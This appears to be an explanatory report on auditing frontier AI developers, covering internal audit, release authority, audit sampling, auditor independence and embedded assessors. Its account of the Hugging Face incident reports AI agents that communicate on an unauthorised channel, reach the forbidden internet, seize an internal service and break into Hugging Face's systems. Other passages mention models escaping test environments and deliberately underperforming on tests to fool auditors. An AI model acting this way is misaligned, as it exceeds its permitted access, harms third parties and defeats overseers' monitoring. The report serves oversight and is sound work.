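4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, and rank the failures by how likely and how severe they are.
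5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles from the first stage, agree with the developers how to reduce the risks, and write a report.

If Northmoor were building a tool to screen job applicants, this procedure could catch an unfair model before it rejected anyone, which an audit after launch could not do. The records it produces would also help outside auditors later. But Schuett counts the procedure as internal audit only in the loose sense, and Northmoor could follow all five stages for every product without its directors learning anything.

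Gomez and colleagues consider four choices a developer faces in setting up the board-level function: what to audit, who does it, how often, and what information the auditors can see. They recommend deciding what to audit by starting from the company's largest risks instead of visiting each department in turn. The head of internal audit proposes a plan, usually for the next twelve months, and the board approves it. At Northmoor, the plan might cover the hazard tests, the protection of model weights and the safety officer's power to stop a launch, but not travel expenses.

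The second choice is whether to employ the auditors. The ratings below are Gomez and colleagues' judgements.

| Arrangement | Risk that outsiders doubt its independence | Risk of missing expertise | Risk to secret information | Risk of high cost or inflexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
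| Outside firm does everything | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

They favour the mixed arrangement for frontier developers. The head of audit can keep the most sensitive material inside the company and bring in specialists for tasks such as reviewing model evaluations. The main difficulty is coordination, because the company must decide who is responsible for each finding and who checks that staff have fixed the fault. A company can also change arrangements as it grows. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018, moved to a mixed one and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

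The third choice is how often to audit. Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two to three years. Between scheduled audits, auditors can do a rapid review or automate some checks to run continuously. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. For an automated check, Northmoor could have software compare the live models with the signed forms every hour. Someone would then have to audit the software too, a problem that Gomez and colleagues acknowledge.

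Access is the hardest of the four choices, because the most useful evidence is often the most dangerous to share. Organisation charts and policies are fairly safe to share. Interviews and incident records are more sensitive, because they can reveal how staff get round the controls under pressure. Gomez and colleagues cite audits related to the Boeing 737 MAX that found staff systematically failed to follow written procedures. Judging a model's behaviour requires technical material such as logs, test results and sometimes the weights, which a thief could use to cause a catastrophe. Companies can reduce this danger by limiting how much auditors see, for how long and on whose computers. OpenAI, for example, gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, time-limited access to the written reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

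### Who can stop a release?

A developer's safety framework usually says something about who approves a dangerous model. It is often less clear about who can switch one off.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, assesses what frontier models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that this group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security practices. The advisory group therefore resembles a second line of defense that does not make the final decision. According to Schuett, the framework OpenAI published in late 2023 also let the board overrule senior management on certain decisions.

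In its first framework, from 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and that officer together made the final decision on releases. Anthropic has since changed the conditions for stopping. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to the latter unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

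This is a judgement about which risks to accept, whether one finds it persuasive or self-serving, and an auditor's evidence about compliance could not settle it. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. An auditor could establish which version applied on a given day, but somebody with authority still had to decide what each version should require.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required that, if a model had reached one of its critical capability levels, a corporate governance body accept the safety argument before the company made the model generally available. Outsiders can learn less from this about which individuals would answer for a bad decision than they can from a named office, such as Anthropic's.

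All three companies have had people or committees with some power over releases, but these do not amount to an internal audit function. Using public information from 2024, Schuett found no sign of an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee at any of them. He acknowledged that these might exist under other names or without public knowledge. Anthropic has a team whose mandate is to demonstrate ways its alignment strategies could fail, which is close to the technical work he wants. Whether such a team counts as internal audit depends on whether it can take its findings to the board without an executive's permission. The developers may now have to create something closer to internal audit, because the White House accord of September 2026 calls for an internal team to check the controls and an independent board committee to receive its reports (Mascellino, *Trump,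 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a control that applies only at release, like Northmoor's sign-off, would not have covered that model.

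People at OpenAI had noticed warning signs long before. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What people noticed or decided |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
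| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and contained the intrusion, discloses it publicly without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI. Responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
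| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

The monitoring worked, at least partly. On 27 June, the alert went off, responders found the cause, and somebody considered whether to stop the test. The decision was wrong in hindsight, and 22 days passed before OpenAI began shutting down the tests for good. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the incident on 5 July did not see the significance of the agents' communication, although another team had seen it in late May. The people who needed the information didn't have it, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid it.

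Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, was the first to report it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI had evidence that its own agents were involved.

Stopping AI agents quickly matters. In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first shutdowns, the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Even the fastest internal audit, a rapid review lasting six to eight weeks, would have been too slow. If one had started on the day of the June alert, it would have finished in August.

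OpenAI now plans to specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who has the right to pause or terminate the activity. These sensible changes suggest that the on-call staff in June lacked clear instructions for a case like this. Staff who must quickly choose between ruining an expensive test and ignoring odd behaviour need to know in advance that they are allowed to stop the test.

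OpenAI's response also included steps that an auditor could have recommended, but only people inside the company could order them and absorb the cost. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company paused training and introduced new safeguards, which OpenAI said would add about 20% on average to the computing needed for some parts of training. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also delayed the release of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

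Outside assessors could still have helped at several points. Before the incident, they could have run a drill in which they told the on-call staff that agents in a test were passing each other messages without permission, then saw whom the staff called. This would have taken little effort and might have exposed the gap between the teams. An embedded assessor, an outsider with ongoing access like an employee's, might have recognised that the June alert mattered and contacted the board's committee, though OpenAI would still have decided whether to stop.

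After an incident, outsiders can ask questions that are uncomfortable for the company, but METR and Redwood Research had limited scope to do this in their assessment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. That covers what the agents did to Hugging Face, but not the observation in late May, the decision of 27 June or the response on 19 July. For those, the public depends on OpenAI's own account, which is frank in places but leaves out who made each decision and why. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with broad access that includes running the models involved.

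Other developers had similar problems and had not noticed. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet from or through a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic already had the records, but someone had to decide to search them for this problem.

### Can insiders be trusted to check their own company?

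Management can capture an internal audit function. The auditors work in the same building as the executives and may hope for a promotion, and Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. A board can make this harder by deciding the head of audit's pay and dismissal itself, and by keeping people from auditing controls they recently helped to design. Schuett's main answer is to use outside auditors as well, which adds a second check without removing the first.

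Even honest internal auditors can slow a company down, because they take up busy researchers' time and their findings can delay a launch. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks it plausible that internal auditors would have found flaws in some of the risk assessments, delaying the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay would benefit society and perhaps the developer too. When Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, its parent company lost $100 billion in market value. This is a better argument for delaying embarrassing launches than dangerous ones, since a company may not bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. The developer's own interest probably won't be enough to prevent dangerous launches, and Schuett concludes that regulation will eventually have to require what companies don't do voluntarily.

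Staff may also keep bad news from the auditors, particularly if they could be personally liable for a mistake. A confidential contact point helps employees who want to speak, but it does less when a team has noticed something odd and doesn't realise it matters, as seems to have happened at OpenAI in May. To bring those cases to light, a company needs rules that require staff to report certain events whether or not they seem important, and managers who don't punish people for false alarms.

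Internal audit also depends heavily on who does it. Schuett found few candidates who understood both auditing and frontier AI, and suggests hiring from both fields and training each group in the other's work. Until enough people have both skills, a developer could easily appoint an experienced financial auditor who checks that every hazard test was signed off but can't tell whether the tests are any good.

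## How far can an outside auditor rely on the company's own controls?

Northmoor's staff run hazard tests on 2,000 changes a year. If retesting one change takes an outsider two working days, retesting them all would take about 18 full-time staff. The auditor therefore has to decide how far to rely on Northmoor's own tests and sign-offs. Financial auditors face the same decision about invoices and payments, and much of their method works for AI, though it works least well for rare, catastrophic faults.

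### The audit risk model

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for auditors of listed companies. The definitions in PCAOB's *AS 1101* split the risk of a wrong opinion into parts, which auditors often combine in one formula:

AR = IR × CR × DR

- Audit risk (AR) is the chance that the accounts contain a material error, meaning one large enough to matter to the people relying on them, and the auditor approves them anyway.
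- Inherent risk (IR) is the chance of such an error before anyone considers the company's controls.
- Control risk (CR) is the chance that the controls fail to prevent the error or catch it in time.
- Detection risk (DR) is the chance that the auditor's own procedures then miss it.

Suppose Northmoor's auditor considers it a material fault if at least 5% of the year's changes went live with a wrong hazard result. The auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 0.8. If the controls would fail a quarter of the time, control risk is 0.25 and detection risk can be as high as 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.25), or 25%. If the auditor does not rely on the controls, control risk is 1 and the limit falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.8, or 6.25%.

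Trusting the company's controls saves the auditor 27 reruns of hazard tests, or 54 working days. When 5% of changes are faulty, a random sample of *n* changes has a 0.95 to the power of *n* chance of containing no faulty ones. The auditor needs to rerun 28 tests to get this chance below 25%, which is enough if the controls can be trusted, but 55 to get it below the 6.25% needed otherwise. The auditor must first check that the controls deserve trust, which means looking through 59 sign-off records at half an hour each, or about four days of work.

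The saving depends on the auditor's estimate of control risk. If Northmoor's controls really fail three-quarters of the time, the auditor who did 28 reruns has an audit risk of 15% instead of 5%. An auditor who put control risk at 6% would meet the target without rerunning anything. The version of the formula in the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, which splits detection risk in two, allows for such cases, although the PCAOB assumes no control is completely effective. The PCAOB also warns that the model omits some factors and that its inputs are matters of judgement.

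Good controls also make a clean report more believable. An insurer reading one wants to know how likely it is that the year contained a material fault anyway, which is not the same as audit risk. Suppose Northmoor's controls are useless, so that 80 years in 100 contain a material fault. An auditor who misses 6.25% of these meets the 5% target for audit risk, giving a clean report in 5 faulty years and, assuming no false alarms, in all 20 sound ones. One clean report in five is wrong. If the controls work as well as the auditor assumed, only 20 years in 100 are faulty. An auditor who misses a quarter of these also meets the 5% target, but only 5 clean reports in 85, or about 6%, are wrong.

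### Design and operation

An auditor who wants to rely on a control has to check whether it would work if people followed it, and whether they do. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a control is well designed if it would prevent or detect material errors when competent people with enough authority operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if such people do operate it that way.

Northmoor's release rule fails on design because its threshold of 60 is too high. Lowering the threshold would fix the design, but the rule would still fail in operation if the safety officer signed without reading the results or could not refuse the head of product.

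An auditor needs evidence that a control works in practice, not just that it is well designed. A PCAOB rule published in the Federal Register (2005) covers companies that want an auditor to confirm whether a serious weakness in their controls still exists. Under the rule, evidence of a control's design alone does not give the auditor reasonable assurance. Similarly, if an AI developer writes new escalation rules after an incident, the rules have to be in use for some time before an auditor can say whether they work.

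The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control, from weakest to strongest evidence: asking people about it, watching them do it, reading the records, and redoing the work. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. If asked, the safety officer at Northmoor would probably claim to read every test result, and if watched by an auditor, would probably read them more carefully than usual. The forms would show a signature and a date, and computer records might show how long each form was open.

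The auditor could redo the officer's work by using the test results for 30 past changes to decide which to approve, without seeing the officer's decisions. If the auditor refused six that the officer had approved, the officer's signatures would be much less reassuring. The auditor should include changes from the weeks before big launches, when the officer was under the most pressure, and vary the tests from year to year so that staff cannot prepare for them.

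### What a clean sample supports

Suppose the rule is that every approval must have complete test results and a signature dated before release. The auditor picks 59 of the year's approvals at random and finds no breaches. If 5% of all approvals broke the rule, the chance of this result would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the breach rate is below 5%. The PCAOB gives nearly the same example, with no breaches in a sample of 60.

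A breach rate of 5% would still mean breaches in 100 changes a year. An auditor would need 299 clean approvals to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, or 20 changes a year. The required sample size hardly depends on how many changes a company makes, so 59 files would support much the same conclusion at a company that made 200,000 changes.

If the auditor finds one breach in the 59 files, confidence that the true rate is below 5% drops from 95% to about 80%. To allow for one breach at 95% confidence, the auditor should have planned a sample of 93. If Northmoor can't find a file, the auditor should normally count it as a breach, because otherwise a company could improve its result by losing files.

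Samples are good at estimating how often something happens but poor at finding one dangerous exception. If exactly one of the 2,000 changes went live without approval, a sample of 59 has a 3% chance of including it, and a sample of 299 has a 15% chance. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read 1,900 files. Financial auditors therefore examine every item that is too important to sample, and sample the rest. At Northmoor, the auditor could read the file for every new flagship model and every weakened safety filter, and sample the minor changes.

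### Changes missing from the log

The auditor drew all of these samples from Northmoor's log of approved changes. If an engineer put a change directly on the servers without logging it, the auditor could not have selected it and would have missed it even after reading all 2,000 files.

The PCAOB makes the same point about accounts. Sampling recorded debts will not reveal unrecorded ones, so the auditor has to start from a source that would include the missing items. To find unrecorded sales, for example, an auditor can start from the shipping documents. Northmoor's auditor could use the servers to list each model version that ran during the year, then look for its signed form. The auditor should also find out who can put a model on the servers without using the normal release tool.

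The server records might be incomplete as well. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents American audit firms, notes that when a control depends on computer-generated data or reports, the auditor must also test the controls over that information. Northmoor's weekly comparison of live models with signed forms is only as reliable as the list of live models. If engineers can edit the list, they could remove unapproved models from it, and the comparison would not detect them.

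The list also has to include models that the company never plans to release, such as the research model in the Hugging Face incident.

### When two checks miss the same faults

Northmoor might argue that two imperfect checks are enough. If the safety officer and the outside auditor each miss 20% of faults, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2).

But the officer and the auditor may both rely on the same hazard tests. If the tests don't cover a dangerous ability, neither of them will notice it. Suppose that their misses have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always miss the same faults. The share that both miss is then

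0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

or 12%, three times as many as before. When the officer has missed a fault, the auditor now misses it 60% of the time.

The audit risk model is valid only if detection risk means the chance that the auditor misses a fault that has already got past the controls. Those faults may be unusually hard to find. In the earlier example, control risk and detection risk were both 25%. If the auditor measured that detection risk on ordinary faults, and the auditor's misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the controls' misses, the true audit risk is 12.5% rather than 5%.

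The figure of 0.5 is invented, and a real auditor would struggle to measure it, but the lesson doesn't depend on the exact number. An independent check that misses 40% of faults would leave 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, undetected, which is better than a correlated check that misses only 20%. Northmoor may therefore learn more from an auditor who writes a fairly crude hazard test from scratch than from one who carefully rereads the company's results.

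### Relying on internal auditors

Northmoor may have an internal audit team that has already tested the sign-offs. An outside auditor can use some of that work under IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013), but remains solely responsible for the opinion, even if a mistake by internal audit makes it wrong.

Before using the work of a company's internal audit team, the outside auditor has to judge whether the team's position in the company protects its objectivity, whether its members are competent, and whether they work systematically and control the quality of their work. If any of these is inadequate, the auditor must not use the team's work. Even if all three are adequate, the auditor must make all the significant judgements, do more of the work personally where risks are higher, and redo some of the team's work.

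The PCAOB similarly says auditors should not use work from people with low competence or low objectivity, even if they are strong in the other. This makes it hard for auditors to use internal work at an AI developer, where the people who understand a model best may be the ones who built it and few internal auditors know the field.

An outside auditor can also use the company's internal auditors and direct their work, which the IAASB calls direct assistance. The company must agree in writing not to interfere. The internal auditors may not make significant judgements, or work on matters that they have reported, or will report, to management or the board. The Australian standard-setter, AUASB, prohibited direct assistance.

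Some developers have teams that look for faults but cannot report independently to the board. Under the IAASB standard, work by people who lack the objectivity, competence or discipline of an internal audit function counts as one of the company's own controls. The outside auditor can still use it but must test it like any other control.

Internal auditors can also rely on outside auditors' work. Standard 9.5 of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) covers how the head of internal audit coordinates with others who provide assurance, including outsiders, and when to rely on their work. The IIA's *Global Practice Guide* (2025) describes how to align these groups' risk assessments and record how much assurance each group gives on each risk.

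### Combined Assurance

Combined assurance extends this coordination to everyone who checks the company. South Africa's corporate governance code is one of its main sources of guidance. The Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025) makes the board responsible for ensuring that managers, risk specialists, internal and external auditors, other outside experts and regulatory inspectors together cover the company's significant risks. The board must also hold assurance providers accountable for working without bias or interference.

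Northmoor's board could start with a map like this one.

| Risk | Northmoor's staff | Internal audit | Outside auditor | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A changed model is dangerous | Run hazard tests | Reads the results | Reads the results | One set of hazard tests |
| A change goes live unsigned | Compare live models with forms | Samples the forms | Traces changes back from the servers | Forms and server records |
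| A thief copies the model weights | Monitor access | Reviews who has access | Hires a team to attempt a theft | Access records and the attempted theft |
| Staff misuse an unreleased model | Nobody checks | Nobody checks | Outside the agreed scope | None |

The last row is a gap the board might have missed without the map. The danger in the first row is that all three groups covering the risk depend on the same tests, which the map would not show without its final column. A board that cuts duplicate work to save money should keep a second set of hazard tests, even though it will look like duplication.

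### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Financial auditors can add errors together because they measure them in money. In one PCAOB example, an auditor finds $3,000 of overstatements in a sample of 50 items, projects $60,000 across all 1,000 items and compares that with the largest total error the auditor would tolerate. AI auditors have no agreed unit for adding up the problems they find. Forty unsigned spelling corrections are less serious than one unsigned change that disables a safety filter. A company also generally can't overstate an account by more than the amount it recorded, but nothing in Northmoor's files limits how much harm a dangerous model could do.

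Northmoor and its auditor could partly solve this by agreeing in advance on a list of breaches that are material on their own, such as releasing any model without a complete hazard test. The hospital and the insurer should have a say in the list, since they rely on the report.

The probabilities are also harder to estimate. Auditors have seen many companies record invoices wrongly, but developers have released few frontier models, and the next one might cause the first catastrophic failure. Suppose a developer has made 20 major releases without a catastrophe. Even if every release carried the same risk, this record would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to 14% per release. At the pace Gomez and colleagues report, one major release every 110 days, 20 releases would take six years. By then, the record of the early models would probably be little help in estimating the risk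 of the latest one. An auditor can still use the audit risk model to see which assumptions matter, but shouldn't present "5% audit risk" as a measured fact.

Companies can deceive financial auditors too. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, from the American securities regulator, the SEC, stresses that auditors must evaluate how managers could commit or conceal fraud. But financial auditors can often check a company's records against someone else's, for instance by asking its customers what they owe. Few people outside Northmoor have records of what an unreleased model can do. A cloud provider might be able to confirm how much computing the company used, but probably not whether staff deleted a bad test result.

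The model itself might also deceive the auditor. This problem has no real counterpart in finance, because an invoice doesn't change when an auditor examines it. A model that deliberately underperforms on tests could fool Northmoor's staff and the auditor in the same way, so the correlation between their misses would be close to 1. If the auditor reran the test 299 times, every result might be misleading. The auditor would need different evidence, such as the model's internal workings or records of how it behaves in real use.

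Northmoor's auditor can therefore reasonably rely on the company's controls for routine changes after testing the sign-offs and tracing changes back from the servers. For a new flagship model, however, the auditor should set control risk at 1 and test the model directly, using tests that Northmoor's staff did not write.

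## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays and hosts it?

To test Northmoor's flagship model directly, an auditor needs the company to hand over the model, provide computers and let its staff talk. Northmoor can do these things promptly, slowly or not at all. It also chose the auditor and pays the fee. The auditor may well be honest, but a hospital that reads a favourable report can't tell whether the auditor found no problems or found some and played them down.

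### Six kinds of independence

An auditor's independence depends on more than who pays. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields, and treated the selection, pay and rotation of auditors as separate parts of independence. For an AI developer, six questions matter.

| Kind of independence | Question to ask | How Northmoor could exert pressure |
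|---|---|---|
| Payment | Who pays, and can they stop? | Hint that next year's contract is in doubt |
| Appointment | Who chooses the auditor and the staff? | Pick the firm with the gentlest reputation |
| Scope | Who decides what to examine? | Leave out models that it uses only internally |
| Access | Who decides what the auditor sees? | Take six weeks to find the sign-off records |
| Publication | Who decides what outsiders read, and when? | Cross out the evidence for a bad finding |
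| Career | Where do the auditors hope to work next? | Mention that the safety team is hiring |

An auditor can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. A charity that refuses Northmoor's money is financially independent, but this won't help the hospital much if Northmoor can reject the charity's staff, choose its questions and edit its findings.

The hiring-software company HireVue had the consultancy ORCAA audit its product, and the public accounts of that audit conflicted. Raji and colleagues conclude from this example that a company can manipulate even hired consultants' work if it manages how the results are published. Employees are more vulnerable to company pressure because the company can dismiss them.

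When a company appoints and pays its auditor, the arrangement can distort the audit even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose the auditor finds that Northmoor broke its release rule. The auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from Northmoor and expects to keep the client for five more years, for a total of $1 million. If an adverse report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, reporting the finding costs the auditor $300,000 on average. If the auditor hides the finding, there is a 5% chance that it will be discovered and cost the auditor $4 million in other business. That is $200,000 on average, or $100,000 less than the cost of reporting it.

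Either of two changes would reverse this. If someone other than Northmoor assigned the auditor, the auditor would no longer risk losing the client over an adverse report, and honesty would cost it almost nothing. If a regulator thoroughly rechecked one audit in five, the chance of exposure would rise from 5% to 24%, and burying the finding would cost the auditor $960,000 on average. Few auditors would calculate this explicitly, but they could still feel the pressure when deciding whether to call a finding "a serious breach" or "an opportunity for improvement".

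### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a randomised trial of changes like these, though on factories rather than AI companies. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have private firms audit their pollution, and the plants chose and paid the auditors themselves.

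The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 of the plants to a reformed system for two years and left the rest in the old one. The reform changed several things at once.

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
- **Pay.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
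- **Checking.** Engineers visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and measured the same pollutants again.
- **Accuracy bonuses.** In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, the audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%.

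Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Firms that audited plants under both systems during the same period reported more honestly under the reformed one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

Average pollution also fell in the reformed group, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. If pollution followed a bell curve, a reduction of this size would move a plant from the middle of the distribution to about the 42nd percentile. The improvement was modest, but the legal limits had not changed, and the plants were responding to more truthful reports reaching a regulator that could punish them.

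The trial is unusually good evidence that letting companies choose and pay their auditors can corrupt audits, and that changing this arrangement can largely fix the problem. It is weaker evidence about which change caused the improvement, because plants in the reformed group got randomly assigned auditors, auditor pay from a common pool, and rechecks of the audits all at once.

Parts of this apply to AI better than others. A second team could rerun a fifth of an auditor's hazard tests on a saved copy of the model, just as the engineers remeasured the same smoke. If the auditor reported that the model completed 52 tasks and the second team got 71, someone would have to explain the difference. Accuracy bonuses would also make sense for these tests, but not for judgements such as whether the board would really stop a launch, because a second measurement can't check them.

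Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI auditing. Gujarat had plenty of firms that could measure smoke, but only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, and some specialise in one kind of risk. AI companies also have more reason than factory owners to fear that an auditor will carry valuable secrets to a competitor. The trial mostly addressed auditors who could have found the truth but didn't report it, whereas an honest AI auditor might still fail to detect that a model is deliberately underperforming during tests.

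### Deep access requires cooperation

An auditor could avoid most of these pressures by never asking the company for anything. Raji and colleagues point to the Gender Shades audit of facial recognition, which outsiders carried out without a contract and which is associated with an advocacy group, the Algorithmic Justice League. For years, the US government's standards institute regularly tested such software but did not measure demographic differences until the League intervened. The institute later found that such software could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

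That approach works when the product is on sale and the harm shows up in its outputs, but it works badly for models that nobody outside the company can use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version shortly before release could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to alarms. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's.

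Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it stands to gain from such access. The argument is still sound, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved.

But employee-like access also gives the auditor an employee's vulnerabilities. The company provides the auditor's laptop and building access and can revoke both. The auditor also has to get along with the staff, because engineers who dislike the auditor will answer only the questions they are asked and won't volunteer that something unusual happened. After a few months of shared lunches, though, the auditor will find it much harder to write that a particular engineer ignored an alarm.

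### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded assessors, and Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

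Two days after that story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Сизов (2026) quotes the main terms in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The six METR researchers get Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of the company's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

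OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with its own task. METR is one of them, so it now works inside both companies.

| Arrangement | What the assessors can examine | Limits on what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, but has no veto |
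| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, saved versions from training, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information and must attest to some facts learned from staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
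| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses, but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has explained the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks of access starting in early December. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce says their access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must also approve each embedded staff member. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. Transluce's independence is therefore strong on payment but weak on appointment and access.

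Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether its models try to subvert the company's control over them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the four claims they will assess, including that training did not encourage subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. These claims set a sensible scope because each could turn out to be false.

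OpenAI selected the training run that METR examines, and METR sets the priorities within it. METR can therefore look for failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed, but only where OpenAI has agreed to let it look.

#### Who controls the report?

None of the published terms lets a company suppress a whole report because it dislikes the conclusion. The companies' narrower powers still matter.

Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about its model architecture. Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". The last phrase could cover almost everything an embedded assessor learns, because the point of embedding is to see what isn't public. Apollo Research's terms are more reassuring, since OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is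 unfavourable.

All three assessors have some right to discuss what readers cannot see. METR can say whether it considers Anthropic's redactions justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research can explain how redactions limit its conclusions, and treats this right as essential to the pilot. Because of these rights, a company that hides something important at least risks a public complaint. But even if an auditor calls a redaction unjustified, readers such as hospitals still don't know what was removed.

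The terms bar Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, which works like a veto over those findings. If Transluce discovered that a model like the one in the Hugging Face incident was deceiving its developers, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the complete, unredacted findings, but not the public. The arrangement may therefore help OpenAI's internal governance more than it helps outsiders.

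Apollo Research may not publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI if an assessor misunderstands an employee's remark. However, assessors can often learn facts about governance, such as whether staff feel able to stop a test, only from what people say. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can disclose that it declined, but not the information itself.

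OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before the findings become public. A delay is clearly right for a flaw that attackers could exploit immediately, but it needs a fixed end. With a major release roughly every 110 days, a 90-day delay that began on release day would give readers less than three weeks with the report before a new model replaced the one it covers.

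#### Are they still external?

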